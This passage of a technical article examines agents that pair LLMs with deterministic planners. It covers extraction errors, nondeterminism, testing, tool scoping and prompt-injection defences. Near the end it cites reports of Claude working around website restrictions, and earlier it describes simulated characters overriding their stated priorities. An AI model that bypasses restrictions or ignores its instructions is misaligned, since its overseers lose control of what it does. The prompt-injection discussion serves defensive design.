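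Other systems have similar error rates. *MistyPilot* (2026), a system for controlling a social robot, made routing mistakes only on the hard cases of one task type, where it chose correctly 96.2% of the time. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), an LLM picked exactly the right set of specialised agents for 113 of 120 questions. Almost all of them needed more than one agent, and a version that could pick only one covered a third of the agents required. Embabel's ranker also picks only one option. If an employee writes "Book Lisbon and cancel my trip to Oslo" and no goal covers both, the system may do one and ignore the other without logging an error.

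*Scriptorium* (2026), a platform for searching digital libraries, has a minimum score like Embabel's, set at 0.7. If the score is lower, the system asks the user a clarifying question that lists the available agents. The LLM produces the score, so 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of being right. A developer can measure the error rate at each score by labeling a few hundred real requests with the correct goal and counting the mistakes. The same requests can be used for testing whenever somebody adds an agent.

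### A firefighter with the wrong priorities

Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner*, let an LLM choose goals for characters in a training simulation for Catalan firefighters. In their scenario, a man called Peter is inside a burning car, and there is a fire extinguisher nearby. Ordinary code lists the currently possible goals, such as saving Peter or putting out the fire. A small version of Mistral picks one, and Fast Downward, a widely used PDDL planner, works out the actions. Whenever the character perceives something new, the LLM chooses again.

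Because code draws up the list, the LLM can't decide to heal somebody who isn't hurt. Its choice within the list was harder to control. The prompt described each character's role and priorities in a few words. A firefighter whose first duty was to save people always did so, but one whose first duty was to put out fires occasionally rescued Peter instead. A paramedic and a bystander also put the rescue first, against their instructions. The bystander held back only when the prompt said explicitly that he should do nothing dangerous if someone more qualified could help.

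Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir attribute this to a kind of common sense the LLM gained in training. It made the characters believable, and rescuing Peter was arguably the better decision. But a travel-booking agent instructed to prefer trains might choose flights for the same reason, and the planner would plan the flight just as well.

The study covers nine scenarios and does not report how often the characters departed from their instructions. The LLM was small enough to run on a mid-range graphics card, and current models probably follow such instructions more closely. If a priority must always hold, the developer can move it into the code that lists the goals. For example, the bystander's list could leave out the rescue whenever a firefighter is present.

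### Form and truth

Once the system has a goal, an LLM turns the message into typed objects, such as a trip with a destination, a date and a budget. If the LLM's output doesn't fit the type, the framework can prompt it again. The default in Embabel's *Configuration* is up to ten attempts. Type checks confirm that an answer has the right form, but not that it is correct. If the message says 12 May and the LLM returns 11 May, the output still passes.

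*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's answer can have the required format and still contain wrong values. The benchmark gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, which lists the fields an answer must have and their types. On 5,000 text records, GPT-5.4's answers fit the schema 99.97% of the time, but it got 82.5% of the individual values right, and fewer than half of its answers were right in every field. No model got more than 83.0% of the values right.

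Strict scoring accounts for some of the gap. "United States" counted as wrong where the reference answer was "American", and GPT-5.4 scored 88.7% on a more lenient measure that gave partial credit. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning where they could. But some of the errors would matter in any application. In a meeting about a product for people aged 15 to 35, one model recorded the target age as "25 to 35", which no schema would reject. Across the meeting transcripts, the best model got only 23.7% of the values right. Having the provider enforce the schema during generation changed value accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points.

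In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), people corrected 100 schema-valid extractions from web pages and changed 31.7% of the values. When a type is very large, the output can fail to fit the schema at all. In *ExtractBench* (2026), no frontier model tested produced valid output for a financial report with 369 fields, though invalid output can at least be detected. A StarPerson has only a name and a star sign, so an LLM should rarely get it wrong when the message contains both.

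The danger is greater when the message leaves something out. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites an earlier study in which models tended to invent plausible values for missing parameters when they should have asked for them. As with the missing star sign, an invented departure city is worse than none, because it satisfies the precondition and the planner then doesn't ask the employee for the real one.

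Ordinary code can catch some of these mistakes, for example by checking whether the extracted city appears in the message. Before booking, it is safer to show the employee the few values that determine what the company pays, with a question such as "Lisbon, 12 May, at most 600 euros?"

### Koog's article example

In the main GOAP example in Koog's documentation, an agent writes and publishes an article. The state has four yes-or-no fields, and each action sets one of them.

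| Action | Runs if | What the LLM does | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create outline | there is no outline | writes an outline | hasOutline |
| Write draft | there is an outline but no draft | writes the article | hasDraft |
| Review content | there is a draft but no review | reviews the article and suggests improvements | hasReview |
| Publish | there is a review and the article is unpublished | nothing | isPublished |

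No plan can skip the review, because Publish requires it. But if the LLM finds in its review that half the statistics in the draft are made up, the code prints the review to the console, sets hasReview to true and doesn't keep the text. Publish requires only hasReview, so the planner's next action publishes the article unchanged. The plan guarantees only that a review took place, but a manager who reads the action names could easily assume that it guarantees approval.

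The writing steps have the same weakness, because hasDraft becomes true even if the LLM returns an empty reply. The example is meant to teach Koog's syntax, and a real publisher would presumably notice an empty draft. But the mistake is easy to copy, and neither the compiler nor the planner detects it.

The repair is to make publication depend on the verdict. This takes a new field, approved, and a new action that revises a rejected draft:

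```
Review:   runs if there is a draft without a review
          belief:  reviewed and approved
          result:  reviewed, feedback saved,
                   approved only if the LLM's verdict is favourable
Revise:   runs if the review rejected the draft
                   and there have been fewer than 3 revisions
          belief and result:  new draft, review cleared,
                   one more revision counted
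Publish:  runs if approved
```

The belief is optimistic, as in Koog's example of the difficult task. Without Revise, a rejection would end the run, because Review doesn't run twice on the same draft.

The plan now depends on the LLM's verdict, so the review has an effect but the run is less predictable. The original example runs the same four actions whatever the LLM writes, as long as no call fails. The repaired version runs between four and ten actions and may end without publishing anything.

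The verdict can also be wrong, and repeating the review makes this more likely to matter. Suppose the LLM approves a faulty draft one time in ten, and the revisions don't remove the fault. With three revisions there are up to four reviews, and the chance that at least one of them lets the draft through is

```
1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34
```

if the mistakes are independent. A check that fails 10% of the time has become one that fails 34% of the time, because the planner keeps going until it gets a yes. The limit on revisions therefore protects quality as well as cost. After the fourth rejection no action can run, and the application can pass the article to an editor.

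A developer can move part of the judgement out of the LLM. Code could test whether every figure in the article appears in the source notes, or an editor's approval could set the field. In Koog's sample, GPT-4o both writes and reviews the article, so a different reviewing model might catch more mistakes.

### An urgency score that switches an action on

In Embabel's example for software issues, the dependence on an LLM's verdict is deliberate. The action for serious issues has this precondition:

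```
issueAssessment.urgency > 0.0
```

This comparison is deterministic, but an LLM chose the score it uses. Elsewhere in Embabel's documentation, a similar action has a threshold of 0.5. An issue with a score of 0.3 would trigger the first action but not the second, and the documentation doesn't explain what 0.3 means. A developer can make the score less arbitrary by describing each level in the prompt, for example "0.8 or more: users are losing data".

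Scores that are too low are harder to notice than scores that are too high. If the LLM scores a spelling mistake at 0.2, the action runs, and whoever deals with the issue will notice the error. If it scores a bug that destroys data at 0, the action never becomes available and the run ends normally. To find such cases, somebody has to read a sample of the low-scoring issues. Code can also set a minimum score for certain customers or keywords, but such rules make mistakes too, as when the support-desk rule treated "download" as "down".

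A developer can also write a condition as a method that calls an LLM directly. Embabel may evaluate a condition several times in one run, and the LLM could give different answers. An action might then be available when the planner makes the plan but not when the action is due to run. Storing a single answer on the blackboard, as the urgency example does, avoids this.

The risk grows with the number of judgements the model makes. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using models that can read images. In one, the model chose the actions itself, based on a picture of the scene. In the other, Fast Downward made the plan, and the model answered yes-or-no questions about the picture, such as whether the robot was holding a bowl, before and after each action.

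| Tasks solved, average | Model chooses the actions | Planner chooses, model judges conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking coloured blocks | 9% | 46% |
| Simulated household | 34% | 5% |

In the blocks tasks, the stronger models judged most conditions almost perfectly, and the planner helped a great deal. In the household tasks, even the strongest models were right less than 90% of the time about some conditions, such as whether an object was within reach, and a single task could need up to 120 judgements. If all 120 had to be right, a model with 99% accuracy would succeed only 30% of the time. A false "no" could leave the planner unable to find a plan, while a false "yes" made the robot keep attempting the same impossible action. Adding a record of the failed attempt to the prompt hardly helped.

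An office agent has far fewer conditions to judge, and text is probably easier to judge than pictures. Even so, five judgements that are each 95% accurate are all correct only 77% of the time. It makes sense to use the LLM only for conditions that code can't test, and to let code check things like whether a flight costs less than 600 euros.

### Tool calls inside an action

The planner treats an action as one step, but the LLM inside an Embabel action can make up to 20 rounds of tool calls by default. In StarNewsFinder, the LLM that looks for news chooses the search terms and which stories to keep. The planner accepts a RelevantNewsStories object even if its list is empty, so the writeup then runs with no stories. The developer can prevent this by having the method return nothing when the list is empty, which makes Embabel plan again.

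ToolScan, a 2024 study that *Beyond the Leaderboard* summarises, sorts mistakes in tool use into seven types. Ordinary validation catches four of them: a tool that doesn't exist, a wrong argument name, an argument of the wrong type, and badly formatted output. Validation generally misses wrong values, too few calls and needless repetition, because recognising them requires knowing the task.

Such mistakes are common. In *Agent-Diff* (2026), which tests agents on business software, 43.3% of runs contained an error in the parameters of a call. A run with such an error can still succeed, because the agent can notice the mistake and correct it. The benchmark scores agents by how the software's data changed during the run, and a developer could use the same method to check a single action. After the action "book a flight", code would check that exactly one new booking exists and that it is for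 12 May.

### When the bookings contradict the plan

Daneshi and colleagues use a conference trip to show how a planner can respond to such mistakes. The planner is Fast Downward, and the booking agent runs on Gemma4-31B, an open model from Google. The agent has the budget, which the planner's description of the trip leaves out. After each booking, a monitor checks the result for three kinds of failure.

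| Failure | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No booking | the agent makes up a booking, or reaches its token limit while still reasoning | try again |
| Contradiction | the agent books a different item from the one in the plan | keep the booking and plan the rest again |
| Impossible timing | the taxi reaches the hotel at 7 p.m. for a 3 p.m. check-in | remove the last booking and plan again |

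The researchers set the temperature to zero, so retrying with an unchanged prompt will mostly produce the same failure. If an agent fails after the booking service has accepted its request, a retry may book a second room. Code should first check the booking service for existing bookings.

When the LLM's action contradicts the plan, the system accepts the result as fact and plans around it, which gives the LLM considerable power. Suppose the plan names a hotel beside the conference centre, but the agent books a cheaper one across the river. The new plan orders the taxi from there. That is sensible if the budget required the change, but the system would do the same if the agent had misread the list of hotels. If no option fits the budget, the system has no response yet. Daneshi and colleagues suggest that a future version could undo earlier bookings to free up money.

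A second LLM agent reports each booking to the planner by writing the new facts into the planning problem. If it leaves out a hotel booking, the planner may book another hotel. If it records a booking that never happened, the planner moves on and the traveller arrives without a room. The researchers acknowledge that code could derive these facts from the action's declared effects, but they chose an LLM because it can handle differently written planning models. A company with one stable set of actions doesn't need that flexibility and would do better with code.

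Daneshi and colleagues report no success rates, so their demonstration doesn't show how often each failure occurred or how often the recovery worked. Singh and colleagues tested what appears to be the same model. On text, 94.5% of its answers fit the schema and 79.8% of its values were right. The agent that updates the planner probably does better, because recording one booking is an easier task.

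### Telling the user

An LLM may also write the message that tells the employee what the system has done. By then the goal has been met and the planner has finished, so replanning can't correct a mistake in the message. If the booking record gives the price as 640 euros and the LLM writes 580, the employee has no reason to doubt the lower figure until the invoice arrives. It is safer for code to copy the flight, date and price from the booking record into the message, and for the LLM to write only the sentences around them.

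## How repeatable a run is when only the plan is deterministic

A deterministic planner returns the same plan whenever the world state, goal, actions, action costs and tie-breaking rule are the same. Developers write the actions before the run and usually set the costs too, but an LLM may choose the goal and supply much of the state. Embabel plans again after every action, so whatever the LLM writes in one step becomes part of the input to the next search. Only the step from a state to a plan is certain to repeat, so the same request can lead to different plans. For example, if an employee sends the Lisbon request twice and the LLM judges a flight suitable in the first run but too late in the second, the planner chooses booking as the next action in the first run and asking the employee in the second.

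Some of the variation has nothing to do with LLMs. Even an agent without one might book a different flight on Tuesday than on Monday because seats sold out, prices changed or a service timed out. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, a developer can fix the random seed so that the decoder repeats its random draws, but web pages and databases can still change.

### Plans that cost the same

The Embabel maintainer writes in *Clarification on Planning Logic and Maven Central Plans* that when the planner has to use cost to choose between two methods with the same signature, "strictly speaking, planning would not be deterministic".

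Embabel's planner always picks the route with the lower total cost, so its choice can vary only when the totals are equal. The documentation gives no rule for choosing between two states with the same estimated total cost. The choice may then depend on a detail such as the order in which the framework found the methods. Java doesn't guarantee that order, so an agent could take one route for months and switch after an upgrade. Ties are likely if developers leave the costs at their default value, because any two methods with the same signature then have the same cost.

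A fixed tie-breaking rule would remove this source of variation. If the planner always chose the action whose name comes first alphabetically, it would choose composeHoroscope over retrieveHoroscope in every tie. The choice would be repeatable but arbitrary, and a developer who renamed a method could accidentally change the agent's route. The maintainer adds that the planner could still justify its decision. In a tie, though, the only justification is that no other plan had a lower cost, which is also true of the rejected plan. It would be better for the developer to give the two actions different costs and use the alphabetical rule only for any remaining ties.

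Costs can also vary between runs if a method calculates them from the blackboard. If an LLM wrote the object that the method reads, the LLM affects the plan through the cost as well as the preconditions.

### Four decisions by the LLM

Suppose an LLM makes four decisions in the Lisbon run that affect which actions follow, and each has some probability of being right.

| Decision | Probability of being right |
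|---|---|
| choosing the goal "book a trip" | 0.98 |
| extracting every field that a precondition needs | 0.97 |
| judging whether the flight is suitable | 0.95 |
| judging whether the hotel is suitable | 0.95 |

If the mistakes are independent and each one changes the path, the share of runs that follow the expected path is

```
0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86
```

About one run in seven departs from the expected path, even though the planner never varies. That share falls each time the developer moves a decision from the LLM to ordinary code.

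| What the LLM still decides | Runs on the expected path |
|---|---|
| goal, extraction, both verdicts | 86% |
| goal, extraction, one verdict | 90% |
| goal, extraction | 95% |
| extraction only | 97% |

These figures assume the code is always right. But faulty code is wrong in the same way every time, so a developer only has to find the fault once.

A developer can't work out how repeatable the agent is from the 86% alone. If every request has the same 86% chance of going as expected, five runs of one request will all follow the expected path only about 47% of the time. The average would also be 86% if 86% of requests were clear and always went right, while the LLM misinterpreted the other 14% in the same way on every run. In that case, repeating a request would always give the same path. Real agents probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and a developer can't find out where from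 a test that sends each request once.

Two runs that follow the same path can still produce different results. StarNewsFinder runs the same four actions for any message that contains a name and a star sign, but its last action uses a temperature of 0.9, so the article will usually differ. Daneshi and colleagues distinguish variation caused by an agent's mistakes from variation caused by its freedom to choose how to carry out a step. Planning researchers have methods for actions with uncertain outcomes, but these don't directly cover an agent that deliberately picks one hotel over another. A company may not want to remove this freedom, since the best hotel can change from week to week, but a test that compares only the order of steps will miss a change of hotel.

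### Temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, an LLM's text can change with the number of requests in a batch. A server that gets exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same answers, but each user controls only one of those requests, and the rest depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, rejects the explanation engineers had often given, that the cores of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order and add up their numbers in that order. The operations that an LLM normally uses to produce text don't depend on which core finishes first.

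The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. The lab then rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten operations raised the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42.

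The 102 matching tokens are somewhat reassuring for a planner-led agent. A StarPerson or a one-word verdict is much shorter than that, so small rounding differences have fewer chances to change it. The match is less reassuring if the model writes a long chain of reasoning before its verdict, because the reasoning can diverge first.

Later systems produced identical answers with less slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, an open-source server. In one test, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, and the deterministic mode produced one. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, so a developer can keep a high temperature and still get the same text twice. LMSYS nevertheless recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

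In a live service, a single request that needs deterministic output can slow down the others. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a case in which one such request forced its whole batch through slower code, and throughput fell by 56%. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the fast code and pads every batch to the same size while the model generates its answers. One generation step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds on an ordinary server, 88.4 with the rewritten operations and 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun guarantees repeatable output only while the hardware, software version and configuration stay the same.

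Like other users' requests, caching can cause variation. Servers often save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, which changes how many tokens they process at once. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied the effect of this reuse by sending each request alone, so that other users' prompts couldn't interfere. *Vosti* (2026) concludes more broadly that the scheduler and cache must be deterministic, as well as the arithmetic.

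A developer who calls a commercial model can't install any of these fixes. Anthropic warns in *Method*, a reference page for programmers, that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic". Some models no longer offer the setting. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores any temperature it receives. Neither StarNewsFinder's setting of 0.9 nor a tester's setting of zero would have any effect on that model.

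### Measured consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how much agents vary from run to run. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 research and file-handling tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where its provider allowed that. The researchers calculated

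```
outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²
```

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Applied to the Lisbon example, with the expected path counting as success, the formula separates the two cases that the average of 86% hides. If every request has an 86% chance, consistency is about 0.51 in the long run. If each request always goes the same way, it is 1.

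Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to solve a task. Across runs, the agents were much more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them in. Superficially rewording a request, such as changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", still changed how well many models did.

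All of these agents were model-led, so the study doesn't measure what a planner would add. A planner is well suited to preventing variation in the order of actions, because it puts the same actions in the same order whenever the state is the same. It can't help when a reworded request leads the ranker to a different goal, or when an LLM succeeds at a step in one run and fails in the next. Reliability improved more on τ-bench than on GAIA, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may be one reason. That fits the case for structure, but they also mention task difficulty and the test procedure as possible explanations. Stronger models released since the study may be more consistent, although two years of earlier releases had brought only small gains in overall reliability.

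### Rules that hold when the plan varies

Some tasks don't need the same result every time, as long as every result obeys certain rules. *SafeRun* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to training plans for runners. An LLM translates the runner's request into a few permitted commands, such as one that sets the type of run for a given day. A solver, a program that searches for a schedule satisfying a list of constraints, then builds the plan. It enforces five safety rules, including that hard sessions can't fall on consecutive days and that no single run can exceed half the week's distance. If no schedule fits, the LLM gets feedback and tries again, with a limit of five rounds.

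The researchers compared this with an LLM that had the rules in its prompt and wrote the plan directly, and with an LLM that could write and run its own planning code. They used five models and 400 combinations of request and runner.

| Average over five models | Plans that obey every safety rule | Instruction-following score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM writes the plan | 79.1% | 69.2 |
| LLM writes its own planning code | 97.6% | 80.3 |
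| SafeRun | 100% | 81.5 |

The 100% score follows almost directly from the design, because the test checks the same rules that the solver enforces. The second score, which another LLM awarded, ranged from 78.7 to 87.3 with SafeRun, depending on the model. It shows how much still depends on interpretation. For example, a runner who asks for three sessions a week may get a safe plan with four.

The solver mattered less for GPT-5, the strongest model, which broke a rule in only one of 400 plans when it wrote them directly and in none when it wrote its own code. A clean record over 400 plans doesn't guarantee that every future plan will follow the rules. The methods might also differ more on requests that conflict with the rules, which the benchmark didn't include. Although Chen and colleagues describe their system as deterministic, these scores measure whether plans stay within limits, not whether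 the same request gives the same plan twice. For a runner trying to avoid an injury, staying within the limits is probably more important than getting the same plan each time.

### Testing plans and replaying runs

A deterministic planner lets developers test plans without calling an LLM. A unit test, which is a short program that checks one piece of code, can set up a world state, request a plan and compare it with the expected one. For the version of StarNewsFinder with two routes to a horoscope, the tests might be

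```
given a StarPerson
    expect  retrieveHoroscope, findNewsStories, writeup
given a StarPerson and a ServiceOutage
    expect  composeHoroscope, findNewsStories, writeup
given a Horoscope but no StarPerson or UserInput
    expect  no plan
```

Each test takes a fraction of a second and always gives the same result. If another team adds an action that changes one of these plans, the test fails before the new version goes live.

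For a small agent, a developer can go further and test every state. Ten yes-or-no conditions allow only 1,024 states, and the planner can compute a plan from each. A program could then check that no plan cancels one trip to pay for another. This check would have caught the plan that cancelled Oslo to book Lisbon, but someone would have had to think of the rule first. A list of all the different plans might be more useful, since a reviewer could notice the cancellation without having anticipated it.

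When something goes wrong in a live run, the developer can replay it if the agent's log contains every object that reached the blackboard, along with the versions of the actions and costs. In the replay, recorded objects replace the LLM's answers and the airline's responses, and the planner computes its plans again. It should make the same choices as before, including the wrong one, so the developer can study the fault repeatedly and turn the recording into a permanent test. This doesn't require deterministic inference, because the replay never calls the LLM.

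Developers can also replay an agent whose LLM chooses each step from recorded outputs, but those choices are part of the recording. If a developer changes an instruction in the prompt, the recording can't show what the LLM would choose now. With a planner, the developer can tighten a precondition, replay the run and see the new plan immediately. The replay works only until the new plan calls for an action that the original run never took, because that action has no recorded result.

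None of this tests the LLM itself. If it extracts the wrong city in one run out of 50, a set of 20 test runs will miss the fault about two-thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Hydari and Iqbal therefore recommend using many runs to measure success rates, types of failure and the points where runs diverge. They also recommend logging the full context that each LLM call received, since a call with a different retrieved document isn't a repeat of the same test.

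### Testing with GOAP, deploying with the Supervisor

If a developer followed Embabel's suggestion to test with GOAP and deploy with the LLM-run Supervisor, the GOAP tests would still be useful for checking the code and prompts inside each action. They would not cover the order of the actions, how often each one runs, or when the agent stops, because the Supervisor makes those decisions after deployment.

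Even the agent that writes market research reports has five possible paths under the Supervisor, assuming each research action runs at most once and the report comes last: no research, either research action alone, or both in either order. GOAP takes only the path without research, and the tester has to write the ReportRequest by hand, so the tests don't check whether the Supervisor's LLM passes on the right topic and companies.

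Embabel describes its planners' behaviour as "always predictable", but a company that tests with GOAP because it needs reproducible paths would lose them if it deployed the Supervisor. If it wants the Supervisor's flexibility, it has to test the Supervisor, running each request many times and recording the order of actions each time.

The reverse arrangement, developing with the Supervisor and deploying with GOAP, is easier to defend. Developers could run the Supervisor on a few hundred sample requests, see which orders it chose and which of them worked, and then write preconditions that produce the good orders. Users would get the control flow that the tests had covered, although requests unlike any of the samples might leave the planner without a plan.

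## What a fixed list of actions prevents and what it allows

In a planner-led agent, the planner can only combine actions that a developer has registered, however much the LLM calls vary between runs. If a shop's support agent has no action that deletes customer accounts, no plan will contain that step, whatever a customer writes and however the LLM interprets it. The LLM's answers reach the planner only as objects on the blackboard, which can satisfy an action's preconditions but can't create new actions.

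Embabel sets a similar limit inside each action. As Embabel's *Tools* explains, a developer grants tools to a single LLM call, so two calls in the same agent can have different tools. In StarNewsFinder, the call that looks for news can search the web. The call that extracts the name and star sign has no tools, so whatever a user types, the worst it can do is return a wrong StarPerson.

A simple model-led agent usually has all its tools available at every turn, so an LLM that has just read a web page can immediately send an email or issue a refund. It can also improvise when it is blocked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, though those found so far had minimal real-world impact. A planner stops if no action on its list helps, even in harmless cases where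 an LLM would have found another way.

The limit is especially useful for databases, where Johnson and colleagues consider it dangerous to give even the best LLM write access. An LLM can fill in a typed object, such as a new delivery address, and ordinary code in a later action can write it to the customer's record. The LLM may get the address wrong, but it can't delete the record if the code can update only that field.

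### Broad tools inside a narrow action

The planner has a record of what each action takes and returns, but not of which tools the action's LLM can use. For example, the documentation has two versions of StarNewsFinder, an action that looks for news. The Java version gives the LLM web tools, and the Kotlin version adds browser automation. Both return RelevantNewsStories, so the planner treats them as the same action, although an LLM that controls a browser can do much more than search. If it can submit forms, it could place an order or send a message, even if no action on the list is meant to do so.

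A command-line shell is broader still. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers an assistant that organises the files on a computer. With a full shell, the assistant might delete many of them by mistake, even without an attacker. Limiting it to two innocuous commands, one that finds files and one that moves them, doesn't make it safe, because together they can move private files to a public drive. In the paper's preferred design, each isolated LLM reads one file and returns only yes, no or a category from a fixed list, and the part of the system that moves files never reads their contents.

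Reading an action's code may not reveal which tools it has. An Embabel action can specify a *tool group* such as "web", and each installation's configuration determines which tools the group includes. One example filter in the documentation admits every tool whose name contains "brave" or "fetch", apart from one local search tool. If a server's operator later adds a tool called "fetch_and_submit", the filter will admit that too. A list of exact names is safer. Each group also declares permissions such as internet access, but the documentation describes these as what the group requires, so they may not block anything.

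A tool can also affect the plan directly. Embabel lets a tool put an object on the blackboard during an LLM call, and that object may satisfy another action's precondition. A developer can also give the LLM a whole agent as a tool. That agent plans and runs its own actions, and its results go back to the first agent's blackboard. A reviewer has to follow these connections as well as read the list of actions to know what a run can do.

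An application built with Embabel can narrow a tool by passing it hidden values, such as the identity of the logged-in customer, which the LLM neither sees nor fills in. The LLM can then ask for an order but can't choose whose orders the tool searches. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the same restriction for customer-service chatbots, so that one user can't return another user's purchase. But when a tool runs on a remote server through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for sharing tools, Embabel by default sends that server all the hidden values, including any login tokens. Embabel's documentation recommends that live systems send only values on an approved list.

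Another Embabel feature blocks repeated calls to the same tool within one LLM loop. It is meant to stop weaker models from wasting tokens, and it lets every call through unless the developer gives each loop an identifier. It would therefore be a poor safeguard against duplicate refunds, which the payment code itself should prevent.

### A refund that skips the fraud check

An agent with only narrow tools can still skip a step that everyone assumed it would take. Suppose a shop's agent has the goal of issuing a refund and can take these three actions, with invented costs.

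| Action | Needs | Adds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | refund request | order | 0.1 |
| Check fraud | order | fraud report | 0.3 |
| Issue refund | order | refund | 0.2 |

The lowest-cost plan looks up the order and issues the refund, with a total cost of 0.3. It leaves out the fraud check because neither the goal nor any other action requires a fraud report. Lowering the check's cost, even to 0.01, doesn't help because the plan's total would still be lower without it. If the check did get into the plan, Embabel's backward pass would remove it as unnecessary.

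GOAP would leave out the lookup of Alice's hobbies in StarNewsFinder for the same reason. That might make an article duller, but leaving out a fraud check may cost the shop money. If a programmer had written the same three steps as a fixed workflow, the check would have run without the programmer having to specify why it was needed.

The developer can bring the check back by changing what the refund requires:

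| Issue refund requires | Cheapest plan | Cost | Effect of a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| an order | look up, refund | 0.3 | there is no report |
| an order and a fraud report | look up, check, refund | 0.6 | none, the shop still pays |
| an order and a favourable fraud report | look up, check, refund | 0.6 | the refund can't run |

In Embabel, the second version requires only an extra input in the method's signature. The check now always runs, but it does not affect what follows, as with the review in Koog's article example. The third version adds a condition on the report's contents, like the urgency condition for software issues. Its plan has the same cost because the developer declares a favourable report as the check's effect, which is an optimistic prediction like Koog's beliefs.

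If the report is unfavourable, the agent also needs another available action, such as passing the case to an employee. As with Koog's reviews, the agent shouldn't be able to repeat the check indefinitely on the same evidence.

This version still has gaps. If the blackboard still contains a favourable report about the customer's previous order, that report satisfies the condition, so the condition should also compare the order numbers. The type FraudReport also doesn't record who produced the report. Suppose a colleague adds an action for sales demonstrations that takes an order and returns a favourable sample report, with a cost of zero. The lowest-cost plan then uses the sample report, has a total cost of 0.3 again, and satisfies every precondition.

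The planner enforces only the constraints that somebody has declared, and many business rules are so familiar that nobody thinks to declare them. For actions that are hard to undo, it is safer to put the essential checks inside the action as well. Before paying, issueRefund could query the fraud department's own records for a favourable report on that order. This check would run under any plan. It would also protect a shop that switched to Embabel's Supervisor, whose LLM might write a favourable report itself.

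### Combinations across teams

The sample report is more dangerous in open mode, where Embabel builds an agent from any actions on the platform. The developers who wrote the refund may never have met the team that wrote the demonstration.

*Core Concepts*, a page in Embabel's wiki, compares open mode to describing a perfect meal and having the whole kitchen staff create something new. Its example is a request to research sustainable tourism in Costa Rica, plan a ten-day trip, book the accommodation and write a travel guide. Unexpected combinations of actions can do little harm in the research or the guide, but the booking spends money.

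Suppose the booking action requires an object called TravelDates. In the agent it was written for, the only action that produces TravelDates asks the traveller to confirm them, so the booking action's author saw no need for a separate check. In open mode, another team's action may produce TravelDates by having an LLM guess them from an article about the dry season. If that action has a lower cost value, the planner will use it, and the agent will book a room for dates nobody confirmed, even though both actions work as intended.

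A more precise type would prevent this. If the booking required ConfirmedDates, guessed dates wouldn't satisfy it, as long as other teams used the type only for dates a traveller had confirmed. Teams therefore have to agree on what shared types mean, and somebody has to maintain that meaning as well as the code.

Embabel's existing controls help only partly. The approver for open mode can veto a goal, but "book a trip" is a reasonable goal, and the danger is in the steps. Pruning is meant to prevent what Embabel calls "action leakage between different agents", but the actions that supply the guessed dates and the sample fraud report would both remain, because each appears in a plan for the goal. A company could instead reserve open mode for actions that only read or draft, and allow payments and cancellations only in agents whose full list of actions someone has reviewed.

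### Keeping hostile text away from control flow

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to make the agent fail. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in text that an LLM will read, such as an email or a hotel description, hoping that the LLM will follow them. Average error rates are a poor measure of this risk. A model that misreads one message in a hundred may be good enough for honest customers, but an attacker can look for a message that it misreads and send it repeatedly.

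Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that an LLM may always be vulnerable to prompt injection. They argue that once the model has read untrusted text, the rest of the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. In 2025 they doubted that general-purpose agents could offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences relied on the kind of language model then in use. They propose six designs for more specialised agents and apply them to ten case studies. They base their argument on how the designs work and didn't measure how often attacks succeed against them.

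The design closest to Embabel is *plan-then-execute*, in which an LLM commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. In one example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan has two steps:

```
read today's calendar
send an email to the boss's address, with text still to be written
```

A hostile calendar entry can change the text of the email, but it can't add a third step or change the address, because the assistant chose the steps and the address before it opened the calendar. The researchers call this protection *control flow integrity*.

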